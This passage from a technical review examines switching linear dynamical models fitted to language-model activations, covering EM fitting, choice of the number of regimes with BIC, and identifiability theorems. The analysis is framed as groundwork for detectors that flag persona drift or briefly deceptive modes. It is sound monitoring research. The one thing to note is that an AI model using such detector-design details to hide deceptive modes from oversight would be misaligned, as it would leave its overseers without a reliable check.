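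They also fitted a switching model to PCA projections. It predicted about as well in some settings, but it split the traces into many short-lived regimes, which they count against PCA. If the activations have no lasting regimes, though, short regimes are the more accurate result, so persistence is a poor basis for choosing between the two projections.

### The Bhattacharyya criterion

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the encoder, based on how much the regimes overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance between two probability densities p_i and p_j is

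B_ij = −log ∫ √( p_i(z) p_j(z) ) dz

It is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For two Gaussians with the same spread whose means are D standard deviations apart, it equals D²/8.

Let f be a projection, B(f) the smallest distance between any two of its regimes, and M(f) the largest squared gap between the prediction of the correct regime and that of a wrong one. For K equally common regimes, Harrasse and colleagues prove that the expected squared error R(f) of a one-step prediction satisfies

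R(f) ≤ E‖ε‖² + (K − 1) e^(−B(f)) M(f)

The first term is the noise that remains even when the regime is known. The second limits the cost of mistaking one regime for another. Writing C for CEBRA and P for PCA, they then state that R(C) < R(P) if and only if

B(C) − B(P) > log( M(C) / M(P) )

This does not follow, because the inequality means only that the second term of the bound is smaller for CEBRA. If one error is at most 2 and another is at most 3, the second error can still be smaller. The bounds can also be loose. In the earlier example, the two modes lie four standard deviations apart, so B is 2 and the bound on the probability of confusing them is 13.5 percent, but the true probability is 2.3 percent. The criterion also leaves out the noise term, which may differ between the two projections.

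The test also depends on scale. Dividing all of a projection's outputs by 10 divides M by 100 but leaves B unchanged, because B depends on distances relative to the spread. The right-hand side becomes log(1/100), or −4.6, while the left-hand side is 0, so the shrunken copy passes the test against the original even though it carries the same information. Unless both projections use a common scale, passing is weak evidence about which one is better.

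The reported results also conflict. Harrasse and colleagues report in their appendix that 16 of 24 cases from reasoning models and 4 of 16 from base models meet the criterion, or half of the total. They later say that all of the cases meet it. If the detailed count is right, the criterion mostly fails for base models, so even if we accept the criterion, it would not justify using the encoder for both kinds of model.

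A more direct comparison would be to train the same kind of probe for a labeled mode on the full vectors, the principal components and the encoder's output, then test all three probes on new conversations. Any drop in accuracy relative to the full vectors would show how much information about the mode each projection had discarded.

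## Fitting the model and choosing the number of regimes

Once each text is a sequence of short vectors, the analyst has to estimate each regime's matrix, offset and noise without knowing which regime was active at which step. Expectation-maximization (EM) does this by alternating between two calculations. Starting from a guess at the parameters, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each regime at each step. It then re-estimates the parameters by running a linear regression for each regime, weighting each step by its probability of belonging to that regime. Carson and Reisizadeh fit their model this way, as do Harrasse and colleagues.

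### The algorithm

Take a trajectory with n steps, where step t goes from z(t) to z(t+1) under regime s(t). Let f_k(t) be the density of z(t+1) under regime k's current rule, a Gaussian with mean A_k z(t) + b_k and covariance Σ_k. Let π_k be the probability of starting in regime k. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Forward pass: set α_k(1) = π_k f_k(1), then compute α_k(t) = f_k(t) Σ_i α_i(t−1) T_ik for each later step. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are the filtered probabilities.
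2. Backward pass: set β_k(n) = 1, then work back with β_k(t) = Σ_j T_kj f_j(t+1) β_j(t+1).
3. Regime probabilities: multiply α_k(t) by β_k(t) and rescale to get γ_k(t), the smoothed probability of regime k at step t. Rescale α_i(t) T_ij f_j(t+1) β_j(t+1) in the same way to get ξ_ij(t), the probability of regime i at step t followed by regime j.
4. Regression: for each regime, choose the A_k and b_k that minimize Σ_t γ_k(t) ‖z(t+1) − A_k z(t) − b_k‖². This is weighted least squares, in which a step counts toward a regime in proportion to its probability of belonging there.
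5. Covariance: set Σ_k to the average of e eᵀ with the same weights, where e is the error that remains after the regression.
6. Transition counts: set T_ij to the expected number of moves from i to j, Σ_t ξ_ij(t), divided by the expected number of moves from i to anywhere. The new π_k is γ_k(1).

With many trajectories, the sums run over all of them. The likelihood, which is the density of the whole dataset under the model, never falls from one iteration to the next.

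The regression should weight each step by the regime probabilities at that step. In the formulas that Harrasse and colleagues print, the forward pass treats z(t+1) as generated by the regime at t+1, but the regression weights z(t+1) by the regime probability at t. This may be only a notation error, but if their code does the same, the first step after each switch counts mainly toward the old regime.

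### One iteration by hand

Suppose a reading takes the values 2, 5, 7, 8, 5, 3 and 2. We start by guessing that regime 1 leaves the reading unchanged (a = 1, b = 0) and regime 2 halves it (a = 0.5, b = 0). In this guess, both regimes have noise variance 1 and persistence 0.9, and they are equally likely to come first. The table leaves out a constant factor that all the densities share.

| Step | f₁ | f₂ | Filtered probability of regime 2 | Smoothed probability of regime 2 |
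|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 5 | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 5 → 7 | 0.135 | 0.00004 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 → 8 | 0.607 | 0.00004 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 → 5 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 5 → 3 | 0.135 | 0.882 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.607 | 0.882 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The falls after the step from 8 to 5 raise the probability that this step is in regime 2 from 0.86 to 0.96. The last step fits both rules fairly well. Its probability of being in regime 2 would be 0.59 by itself, but the steps before it raise this to 0.91.

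The regressions then give a = 0.61 and b = 3.62 for regime 1, and a = 0.60 and b = 0.12 for regime 2. Regime 1 now pulls the reading toward 9.3, and regime 2 pulls it toward 0.3. The expected counts are 2.08 stays in regime 1, 0.99 moves from 1 to 2, 0.08 moves from 2 to 1, and 1.85 stays in regime 2, so the persistences become 0.68 and 0.96. The log-likelihood rises from −16.6 to −2.0.

Much of that rise comes from overfitting. Regime 2's noise variance drops from 1 to 0.025 because a line can pass very close to three points. If a regime held only two steps, its line could pass through both exactly, and the likelihood would grow without limit as the variance shrank to zero. Harrasse and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.0001 to each variance.

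### When the continuous state is hidden

The forward pass is exact because f_k(t) is a number once the analyst observes z(t) and z(t+1). All regime histories that end in the same regime then have the same probabilities for what follows, so the algorithm can add up the histories' probabilities and carry only K numbers forward. With four regimes and fifty steps, this takes about 800 multiplications.

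In a true SLDS, each history of regimes implies a different estimate of the hidden z(t). Two histories that end in the same regime still predict different measurements, so adding them together loses information. *Expectation Propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (2013) notes that exact inference here is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

One family of approximations merges the regime histories, replacing several Gaussian estimates with a single Gaussian that has the same overall mean and covariance. Expectation propagation does this in both the forward and backward passes. *Sequential Inference for Latent Force Models* (2012) keeps several Gaussians instead of one, with the number set by the available computing power.

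Variational methods replace the true distribution of the hidden quantities with a simpler one and maximize a lower bound on the likelihood. Alameda-Pineda, Drouard and Horaud (2020), in *Variational Inference and Learning of Piecewise-linear Dynamical Systems*, derive versions for filtering and smoothing. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) approximates only the continuous state, then computes the regime probabilities exactly given that state. Linderman and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing a random continuous path given the regimes and drawing the regimes given that path.

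A hidden state also has no natural coordinates. If each regime has its own measurement matrix C, the analyst can change one regime's coordinates without changing its fit to the data, as *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out for recordings of neurons. The matrices of different regimes can't be compared until the analyst chooses a common convention for the coordinates. Using observed activations instead of a hidden state avoids all of these difficulties.

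### Starting values and unused regimes

Even with exact regime probabilities, EM may not find the best parameters. *A Markov-switching dynamic matrix factor model for the high-dimensional matrix time series* (2025) notes that EM is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point of the likelihood, which may be far from the global maximum. For example, if both regimes start with the same rule and the same switching probabilities, EM assigns half of every step to each regime, fits the same regression to both, and never separates them.

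The usual protection against local maxima is to run EM from many starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) used 150 random starts for each fit, even though the data were one-dimensional and the models had at most five states.

In their false-belief experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh initialized EM with k-means, which groups vectors by location. This works poorly when two regimes pass through the same place. In the example above, the steps from 5 to 7 and from 5 to 3 start at the same value, so k-means on the starting values would group them together even though they follow different rules. Linderman and colleagues instead estimate the continuous states with a form of PCA, fit a Markov switching autoregression to those estimates, and initialize their SLDS with the resulting regimes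 and rules.

During the fit, some regimes are left with few or no steps. In 40 dimensions, each row of A_k and its offset together have 41 coefficients, so the regression for a regime with fewer than 41 steps has no unique solution. Harrasse and colleagues add a small constant to the regression, which lets the calculation run but does not make the estimate meaningful. However, a rarely used regime is not always a mistake, because a model may deceive in only a few steps.

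Harrasse and colleagues report how many regimes a fit effectively uses as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the shares of time spent in each regime. Four equally common regimes give 4, but shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give only 1.2. A low value could therefore mean either that some regimes are unused or that they are rare modes that matter.

### Priors on persistence

An analyst who expects modes to last can add imaginary counts to the transitions when fitting the model. Harrasse and colleagues add one to every entry of the transition table "to encourage persistence", but equal counts reduce persistence because they pull all the probabilities toward 1/K. In the worked example, they would lower the persistences from 0.68 and 0.96 to 0.61 and 0.72. Adding one only to the counts for staying in the same regime would raise them to 0.76 and 0.97.

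This error works in their favor, because such a prior cannot have created the long stays they found. They also varied the added count from 0 to 5 and found almost no change in their summary measures of the regimes, as expected with thousands of transitions in the data.

A prior that does favor staying is the sticky one in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (2009), which introduced it because the ordinary version gave high probability to models that switched unrealistically fast. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2010) applies it to both switching autoregressions and SLDSs. Before any data, the expected probability of moving from regime j to regime k is

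α/(α + κ) · β_k + κ/(α + κ) · δ(j, k)

where β_k is the overall share of regime k, α sets how closely each regime follows those shares, κ is the extra weight on staying, and δ(j, k) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. (These α and β are unrelated to those in the forward and backward passes.) With α = 2, κ = 8 and a share of 0.2, the expected persistence is 0.84, compared with 0.2 when κ = 0. The prior also leaves surplus regimes with almost no probability, so the analyst sets only an upper limit on K.

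The prior can matter a lot on short conversations. In *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026) modeled estimated emotion in 57 medical consultations. Regimes lasted 3.04 utterances on average under an ordinary hidden Markov model and 9.66 under a sticky one. Both models were fitted to the same conversations, so the difference comes from the modeling choices, and the longer regimes are not evidence that emotions last that long.

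### The Bayesian information criterion

More regimes always allow at least as high a likelihood, so the analyst needs another way to choose K. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

where L is the maximized likelihood, p is the number of free parameters and N is the number of observations. The analyst fits models with several values of K and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. For a Markov switching autoregression in d dimensions,

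p = K(K − 1) + K(d² + d + d(d + 1)/2)

The first term counts the transition probabilities, and the second adds the parameters of the K regimes.

With 4 regimes in 40 dimensions, the model has p = 9,852 parameters. Carson and Reisizadeh have 40,000 transitions, only about four transitions per parameter, but each one supplies 40 numbers. That is enough data for common regimes. A regime active in 1 percent of steps, however, would have only 400 vectors to estimate the 820 distinct entries of its covariance matrix.

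However, they chose four regimes by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the errors of their single linear model and applying BIC and a related criterion to the mixture, rather than by comparing switching models. The mixture ignores the order of the steps, so this method estimates the number of clusters in the errors rather than the number of regimes in the sequence.

Harrasse and colleagues state that they select K "per trajectory". A model with five regimes has 110 parameters even in a three-dimensional embedding, while a trace of 30 sentences has 29 transitions and so provides only 87 numbers to estimate them from. However, they also average the starting probabilities over trajectories, which suggests that they fit many traces together. In that case, 110 parameters are easy to estimate, but if they chose K separately for each trace, the chosen values mean very little.

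With so little data, BIC does not protect against overfitting, because its derivation assumes a large N. In the worked example, a single linear rule has 3 parameters and a BIC of 29.8. The two-regime model has 8 parameters for 6 steps, yet after one iteration its BIC is already lower, at 18.4, so BIC selects it.

The penalty also depends heavily on the dimension of the projection. With 40,000 transitions in 40 dimensions, a fifth regime has to raise the log-likelihood by 0.33 per step to lower the BIC. In three dimensions, 0.003 per step is enough. The number of regimes found with one pipeline therefore can't be compared with the number found with another.

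### Why BIC tends to select too many regimes

BIC works well when there is plenty of data and one of the candidate models generated it. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023) tested it on simulated hidden Markov models. When there were three true regimes, BIC selected three in 49 percent of series with 250 observations and 96 percent of those with 500. In nearly all the other series, it selected too few.

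Activations do not come from a switching model, and in that case BIC instead selects too many regimes. Suppose the true process follows a single smooth curve with no switches. Two straight lines fit the curve slightly better than one, and if the trajectory stays on one part of the curve for several steps, a switching model can assign a regime to each part. The improvement in log-likelihood grows in proportion to N, whereas the penalty grows only with log N, so with enough data BIC will select the extra regime however gentle the curve.

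A few thousand steps of data can be enough for BIC to select a second regime because of a small misfit. Suppose the gap between the fitted line and the true relationship has a standard deviation one-tenth that of the noise. Removing this misfit would raise the log-likelihood by about 0.005 per step. In one dimension, the second regime adds five parameters, so if it removed all of the misfit, BIC would select it after about 4,200 steps. Linderman and colleagues split the Lorenz system, a more extreme case, into two linear regimes.

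Curvature is only one source of surplus regimes. Pohle and colleagues simulated an animal with two behavioral states and fitted models with two to five states to 100 series of 5,000 observations. When the fitted model was correct, BIC chose two states every time. They then added complications that the model ignored:

- When one state's distribution had a heavier tail than the model allowed, BIC chose three states in all 100 series.
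- When successive readings within a state were correlated, it chose three in 95.
- When the lengths of stays in one state did not follow the pattern a Markov chain implies, it again chose three in all 100.

The extra state fit structure unrelated to a third behavior. Activation data probably have all of these complications. Extra regimes also make persistence ambiguous, because a model can split one true regime into identical copies and switch between them at any rate.

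A stricter criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, scores the data together with the most probable regime sequence, which penalizes regimes that overlap. In five of Pohle and colleagues' seven complicated scenarios, it selected two states for at least 92 of the 100 series. But it can merge similar real states, so it could miss a persona whose activations mostly overlap with the default assistant's.

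Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal rule can settle the number of states, and recommend weighing the criteria against the purpose of the analysis, expert knowledge and checks of the fit. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits hidden Markov models to the changing weights of networks during training. It selects K by BIC, then checks that the likelihood of held-out training runs has also stopped improving much at that value. For activations, the held-out data should be whole conversations, because neighboring sentences are too similar for a fair test. Held-out testing guards against fitting noise, but not against adding regimes to follow a real curve, because those regimes also improve predictions on new data.

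For detection, it is better to choose K by how well changes of regime match labeled mode switches in held-out conversations. With enough labels, an analyst could skip the search for regimes and set K to the number of labeled modes. The labels would then replace the probabilities γ in the regression and the transition counts, but the analyst could no longer find a mode that nobody had labeled.

### Simpler models to fit alongside

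A switching model combines clusters, persistence and linear rules. Removing each in turn shows which the data support. The parameter counts below assume 40 dimensions, with four regimes or clusters where the model has them.

| Model | What it leaves out | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One linear autoregression | All switching | 2,460 |
| Gaussian mixture | Order in time and linear rules | 3,443 |
| Gaussian hidden Markov model | Linear rules | 3,452 |
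| Markov switching autoregression | Nothing | 9,852 |

If the Gaussian mixture identifies labeled modes as well as the switching model does, the regimes are just regions of activation space, and the analyst can classify each vector separately. If only the hidden Markov model matches the switching model, persistence helps but the matrices A_k are unnecessary.

Carson and Reisizadeh's full model has an R² of 0.74 in 40 dimensions. The baseline, a single linear rule in the same 40 dimensions, reaches 0.58, so switching adds 0.16. This is a fairer estimate than the 0.23 gain over their linear model of the unprojected vectors, which reaches 0.51. A version with four regimes that differ only in a constant offset reaches 0.35, so the linear rule contributes more to prediction than the switching does.

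Harrasse and colleagues find smaller gains over a single linear autoregression, between 0.035 and 0.116 on two sets of mathematics problems. In all six comparisons, the gain is larger for the base model than for its reasoning-tuned version. This is somewhat surprising given their conclusion that tuning creates a richer set of regimes, although a richer set need not improve prediction of the next step.

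All such comparisons have to predict z(t+1) from regime probabilities that use nothing later than z(t). Smoothed probabilities also use z(t+1), so they favor whichever rule fits it, which gives the switching model an advantage that a single linear model cannot have. Carson and Reisizadeh define their predictions with probabilities that use only past and present vectors, but say they computed those probabilities by forward-backward inference, which normally produces smoothed ones. If they used smoothed probabilities, part of the 0.16 comes from information in later vectors.

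## What the identification theorems guarantee

Imagine a reading that halves at every step, while a fair coin decides whether it also changes sign. With Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the process has two regimes:

- Keep the sign: z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + ε(t)
- Change the sign: z(t+1) = −0.5 z(t) + ε(t)

Another analyst could say that the coin decides whether the reading heads above or below zero:

- Go above: z(t+1) = 0.5 |z(t)| + ε(t)
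- Go below: z(t+1) = −0.5 |z(t)| + ε(t)

For any current reading z(t), both descriptions make the next reading an even mix of two Gaussians, centered at 0.5|z(t)| and −0.5|z(t)|, so they fit every dataset equally well. If one analyst builds an alarm for "change the sign" and another builds one for "go below", the alarms would go off at different steps, because the two regimes coincide when z(t) is positive but are opposites when it is negative. No amount of data could show which alarm was right.

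A switching model is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes its parameters, apart from the order of the labels. Several theorems prove this for broad families of switching models, but only by restricting the rules. For example, an analyst who allows only linear rules always gets the sign-changing description, because the absolute value is not linear. The restriction makes the answer unique, but it does not make it a better account of whatever produced the data.

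### From mixtures to paths

The theorems build on a result about finite mixtures, which are weighted averages of finitely many distributions, such as 70 percent of one Gaussian and 30 percent of another. As *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* recounts, Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable exactly when the family's members are linearly independent. Linear independence means that a weighted sum of finitely many different members, with positive or negative weights, is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero.

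If two mixtures have the same distribution, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of component distributions that is zero everywhere. If the component distributions are linearly independent, all the weights in that sum must be zero, so the mixtures are the same. Conversely, if some weighted sum with nonzero weights is zero everywhere, moving its negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same distribution. Uniform distributions are not linearly independent, because the uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is the average of the ones from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

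Distinct Gaussian densities are linearly independent. To see this in one dimension, suppose a weighted sum of finitely many of them is zero everywhere. Far enough to the right, the density with the largest variance (or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest mean) is much larger than all the others. The others can't cancel it there, so its weight must be zero. Removing it and repeating the argument shows that every other weight is zero too.

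A switching model is also a mixture. Over T steps, K regimes can follow one another in K^T ways, and each of these paths contributes one component:

p(z(1), …, z(T)) = Σ P(s(1), …, s(T)) · p(z(1) | s(1)) · p(z(2) | z(1), s(2)) · … · p(z(T) | z(T−1), s(T))

The sum runs over all paths, and here s(t) is the regime that produces z(t). With two regimes and three steps, there are eight components. The path probabilities are the mixture weights, so the model is identifiable if the path components are linearly independent.

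That does not follow from the independence of Gaussians, because each z(t) appears twice, as the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next. It can fail, as in the coin example, where the four rules are all different but at every z(t) the densities for "keep" and "change" add up to the same total as those for "go above" and "go below".

### The theorem for Markov switching models

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring analytic rules. A function is analytic if a power series reproduces it around every point, and two analytic functions that agree throughout some region, however small, agree everywhere. The absolute value fails at zero, where it changes abruptly from one line to another. The theorem makes these assumptions:

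- The number of regimes is finite, though the analyst need not know it.
- Each regime produces the next vector from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are analytic functions of the current vector.
- Any two regimes differ in mean or covariance for at least one current vector, and they also have different Gaussian distributions for the first vector.
- The path probabilities do not depend on the vectors.

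Under these assumptions, the distribution of the sequences determines the number of regimes, their rules and the probability of every path, up to relabeling. If the regimes follow a stationary Markov chain, it also determines the transition probabilities.

The main part of the proof is the two-step case. Let p_i be the density of the first vector in regime i and q_k the density of the second vector under rule k. Suppose Σ_{i,k} λ_ik p_i(z(1)) q_k(z(2) | z(1)) = 0 everywhere for some weights λ_ik. Distinct analytic rules can coincide only on a set of zero volume, so the q_k are different Gaussians for almost every z(1). Different Gaussians are linearly independent, so Σ_i λ_ik p_i(z(1)) = 0 for each k and almost every z(1). The p_i are also different Gaussians, so every λ_ik is zero. Induction extends the result to longer sequences.

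Linear rules are analytic, so the theorem covers the Markov switching autoregressions that researchers have fitted to activations, provided that no two regimes match in all three of A_k, b_k and Σ_k. Regimes that differ only in their noise, Σ_k, meet this condition.

The theorem concerns the exact distribution, which an analyst could know only with unlimited data. Harrasse and colleagues state that the maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true parameters as the sequence grows, if the analyst knows K and the activations follow the model. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues warn that, in practice, estimation in high dimensions is very sensitive to tuning.

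Even if we know each regime's rules exactly, we may still misidentify which regime is active. Suppose two equally likely regimes predict next values one standard deviation apart. The best guess from a single step is then wrong 31 percent of the time. When regimes persist, we can combine evidence from several steps, but this delays detection.

### Hidden states and flexible encoders

When the state z(t) is hidden, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues assume that the observer sees y(t) = f(z(t)) plus Gaussian noise of known distribution, where f is piecewise linear. If f is also continuous and never maps two states to the same point, the data determine f and the hidden process up to an affine map. A second fit can differ only by replacing z with z′ = Mz + c, for some invertible matrix M and vector c, which changes a linear regime's matrix from A_k to M A_k M⁻¹.

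This ambiguity is harmless for an alarm, because the regime probabilities are the same in either set of coordinates.

Much less is identifiable without some restriction on f. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for mixtures with no temporal order. If f can be any invertible function, the data do not determine even the number of components, because f can split one cluster into several or merge several into one.

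Harrasse and colleagues' encoder is also a flexible nonlinear function. Once it is trained, the theorem for observed vectors can apply to its output, so each encoder has at most one correct set of regimes. But a different encoder trained on the same activations could have another set, and the theorem does not determine which encoder to use.

### Switching that depends on the state

A language model's next mode presumably depends on what it has just written, but the theorem for Markov switching models assumes no such dependence. In the same 2026 paper, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues extend the theory to recurrent switching, where the probability of moving from regime j to regime k is a function Q_jk(z) of the current vector. The path weights then vary with the data, so the mixture argument no longer covers the whole model.

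The rules of the regimes are still identifiable if their means are analytic and their Gaussian noise is independent across coordinates. To recover the switching probabilities as well, the proof requires Q to be analytic and adds two assumptions:

- **Sticky regimes.** In some region of the space, every regime persists with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is below 1/2.
- **Likelihood separation.** For every regime there is a history within that region in which each step is more than e^ℓ times as likely under that regime as under any other, with ℓ > log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). The histories all end at the same vector, and each is long enough to raise the filtered probability of its regime above 1/2.

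A case with two regimes shows why the histories must end at different vectors of filtered probabilities. Suppose regime 1 has a filtered probability of 0.9 after one history and 0.2 after the other. Let x be the probability of staying in regime 1, and y the probability of switching from regime 2 to regime 1. The probability that regime 1 comes next is then 0.9x + 0.1y after the first history and 0.2x + 0.8y after the second. If the data show that these probabilities are 0.865 and 0.27, the only solution is x = 0.95 and y = 0.1. If both histories ended at the same filtered probabilities, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would fit.

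The theorem also covers a state observed only through an unknown invertible map, but this requires covariance separation, which means that each regime must have at least one coordinate in which its noise is at least as large as every other regime's. At extreme values of that coordinate, the regime's density dominates, which lets the proof match the regimes of two equivalent models one to one. A mode whose activations varied less than the default assistant's in every coordinate would violate this assumption. Models fitted to activations so far don't need the assumption because they treat the vectors as observed.

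### The cosine example

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues illustrate likelihood separation with three regimes in one dimension. The noise variance is 0.1 and the means are

m_k(z) = cos(z + π(k − 1)/2), for k = 1, 2, 3

When a step lands exactly on its own regime's mean, the margin ℓ is the squared distance to the nearest mean of another regime, divided by twice the noise variance. A one-step history ending at 1 meets this condition for regime 1 if it starts at 0, for regime 2 if it starts at −π/2, and for regime 3 if it starts at π. (The paper prints π/2 and −π/2 for regimes 2 and 3, which do not fit its formula.) In all three cases, the nearest other mean is 0 and the noise variance is 0.1, so the margin is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5.

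If the three regimes are equally likely at the start, one step is enough when

ℓ > log((2 + ε)/(1 − ε))

The right-hand side is 0.69 if the regimes never switch and rises toward 1.61 as ε approaches 1/2, so a margin of 5 is always enough.

An endpoint of 0.5 is harder because of regime 2. When the step starts from −π/6, regime 2's mean is 0.5 and regime 1's is 0.87, so the margin is only 0.67, short of 0.69. One step is therefore not enough even with perfect persistence, because the odds start at 2 to 1 against regime 2 and the step is only 1.95 times as likely under regime 2. A second step with the same margin would be enough if persistence were at least 0.95. The process still satisfies the assumption, which requires only one suitable endpoint, because the endpoint 1 is suitable.

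Large margins are easier to reach in many dimensions because every coordinate adds to them. If two regimes' predictions differ by half a standard deviation in each of 40 coordinates, the margin is 40 × 0.25/2 = 5. The persistence that Harrasse and colleagues report requires only a small margin. For example, if every regime in the base version of Llama had the reported average persistence of 0.70, the margin would have to exceed 0.62. But even with that average, some regime could persist less than half the time, and then the theorem would not apply.

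It may be harder to find histories that share an endpoint. If the default assistant and a drifted persona occupy distant parts of the activation space, histories from the two modes will rarely end at the same vector in real conversations. Estimates of the switching probabilities at any one vector would then depend on extrapolation.

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues also tested what recurrence adds, using videos of a ball bouncing in a box. The four regimes were the ball's diagonal directions of travel, and it changed regime when it hit a wall. In identifying the regimes of frames the models had seen, the recurrent version had an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, and a version with fixed switching probabilities had 0.87. When the models had to predict the regimes of the next 36 frames, the scores were 0.93 and 0.36. Fixed probabilities may therefore be adequate for labeling a finished conversation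 but poor for anticipating a switch.

Neither theorem accounts for the user's messages. In a dialogue, these messages partly depend on the model's earlier replies, so even switches that the user provokes can depend indirectly on the activations.

### Other kinds of noise

The noise in activations may not be Gaussian. Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, prove identifiability for noise from exponential families, which include the Gaussian, gamma and Laplace distributions. They also allow instantaneous effects, in which one coordinate influences another within the same step. These effects arise when coordinates influence each other faster than measurements are taken, which could happen if the model's activations are recorded as one vector per sentence.

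In return, the theorem needs more technical assumptions. The next vector must be an analytic, invertible function of the noise, and a finite number of polynomial terms must capture everything that distinguishes the regimes. The theorem also excludes recurrent switching, in which the switching depends on the state. These theorems therefore guarantee identification with non-Gaussian noise or with recurrent switching, but not with both.

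With linear rules and Gaussian noise, a model with instantaneous effects can be rewritten as one without them. Solving z(t) = B z(t) + A z(t−1) + ε(t) for z(t) gives an ordinary linear rule with the matrix (I − B)⁻¹A and correlated noise, which the theorem for Markov switching models already covers.

Hulsman and colleagues simulated series with three regimes, ten dimensions and skewed gamma noise, then compared their own method with a switching model that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise. When the rules were linear, the Gaussian model identified the correct regime 95 percent of the time and their method 94 percent. When the rules were nonlinear, the Gaussian model fell to 38 percent, barely better than guessing among three regimes, while their method reached 97 percent. A model that assumes the wrong noise can therefore work well, but the theorem for Gaussian noise can't be used to predict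 when it will fail.

### Splitting a regime without changing the data

The theorem for Markov switching models compares models whose regimes are all distinct. A fitted model with too many regimes can contain duplicates, and Harrasse and colleagues show what this does to persistence. They take a regime r and replace it with m copies that share its matrix, offset and noise. The new transition probabilities are as follows:

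- From another regime i to copy ℓ: α_ℓ T_ir, where the shares α_ℓ add up to 1.
- From any copy to another regime j: T_rj, as before.
- From copy ℓ to copy ℓ′: T_rr Q_ℓℓ′, where each row of Q adds up to 1 and Q leaves the shares α unchanged.

The chain starts from its long-run distribution, in which copy ℓ has share α_ℓ π_r, where π_r is the long-run share of regime r.

To see that the data keep the same distribution, erase the copy numbers, so that every copy is simply r again. Another regime i now enters r with total probability Σ_ℓ α_ℓ T_ir = T_ir. From r, the chain moves to j with probability T_rj and stays in r with probability T_rr, whichever copy it was in. The erased sequence is therefore a Markov chain with the original transition probabilities and the original starting distribution. The copies also share one rule, so the density of the vectors along a path depends only on the erased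 sequence. Adding up all the paths that differ only in their copy numbers gives back the original model. (The published proof compares only the distribution of one vector given the previous one, which does not settle the distribution of whole sequences.)

Persistence does change, because a move from one copy to another now counts as a switch. If δ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ Q_ℓℓ is the average probability of keeping the same copy during a stay in r, the overall persistence falls by

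π_r T_rr (1 − δ)

Suppose a regime has a weight of 0.4 and a self-transition probability of 0.9, and when the regime persists, the model stays in the same copy of it half the time. The model's persistence then falls by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, for example from 0.90 to 0.72. If the model always alternated between two copies, the loss would be 0.36, and if it never switched copies, there would be no loss. All of these models fit the data equally well.

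If a detector reports every change of regime, a loss of 0.18 means it reports a false switch about every six steps. An analyst can prevent this by comparing the fitted rules, merging regimes that are nearly the same, and adding their probabilities before raising an alarm.

Harrasse and colleagues offer the result as an explanation for the sharp drop in persistence they see once K passes a certain value. The proof shows that persistence can drop without any loss of fit, but not that fitting will produce such a drop. They argue that EM will not settle on duplicate regimes that never switch between each other, which is plausible but doesn't determine how large the drop will be. With real activations, an extra regime may also fit a curve in the data instead of duplicating a regime, so the drop is weak evidence that the analyst has found the true number of regimes, or that one exists.

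### The assumptions and a transformer

All of these theorems begin with data from a switching model. A transformer departs from that in several ways.

The theorems for Markov switching and recurrent switching assume that, given the regime, the next vector depends only on the current one. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any earlier token, such as an instruction in the user's first message. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* extends the result to cases where the next vector depends on a fixed number of earlier vectors. But in 40 dimensions with four regimes, each additional vector adds 6,400 parameters, so a window of 50 sentences would need 320,000. Carson and Reisizadeh's trajectories have only about four transitions each, far too few to fit a model with such a long memory.

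The text so far and the model's weights determine the probabilities of what comes next, so text generation is a Markov process if the state includes the whole context. A projection of a Markov process, which keeps only part of the state's information, is usually not Markov because the discarded information can help predict the future. Merging the copies of a regime preserved the Markov property because every copy had the same probabilities of leaving.

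Projecting a process onto fewer dimensions can create regimes that the full process doesn't have. Suppose a point makes a quarter turn at each step, moving from (x, y) to (−y, x). This one linear rule describes the process completely. Starting from (1, 0), the x coordinate runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and so on. Someone who sees only x cannot tell from the value 0 whether 1 or −1 comes next. A switching model can fit this sequence perfectly with two regimes, "subtract 1" and "add 1", that alternate every two steps. These regimes predict well and would reappear in every new dataset, even though the point always follows the same rule. Something similar could happen in Carson and Reisizadeh's data, because the directions they discard hold a large share of the variance.

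Random token sampling can also create regimes. If a language model in a single mode can begin its next sentence with either "So" or "Wait", the vectors that follow may form two clusters. A Gaussian switching model would then need two regimes to describe one mode.

Harrasse and colleagues' training objective scales every embedding to length 1. If the switching model receives these scaled embeddings, its data all lie on a sphere. Gaussian noise would move the trajectory off the sphere, so the model could not describe the data exactly.

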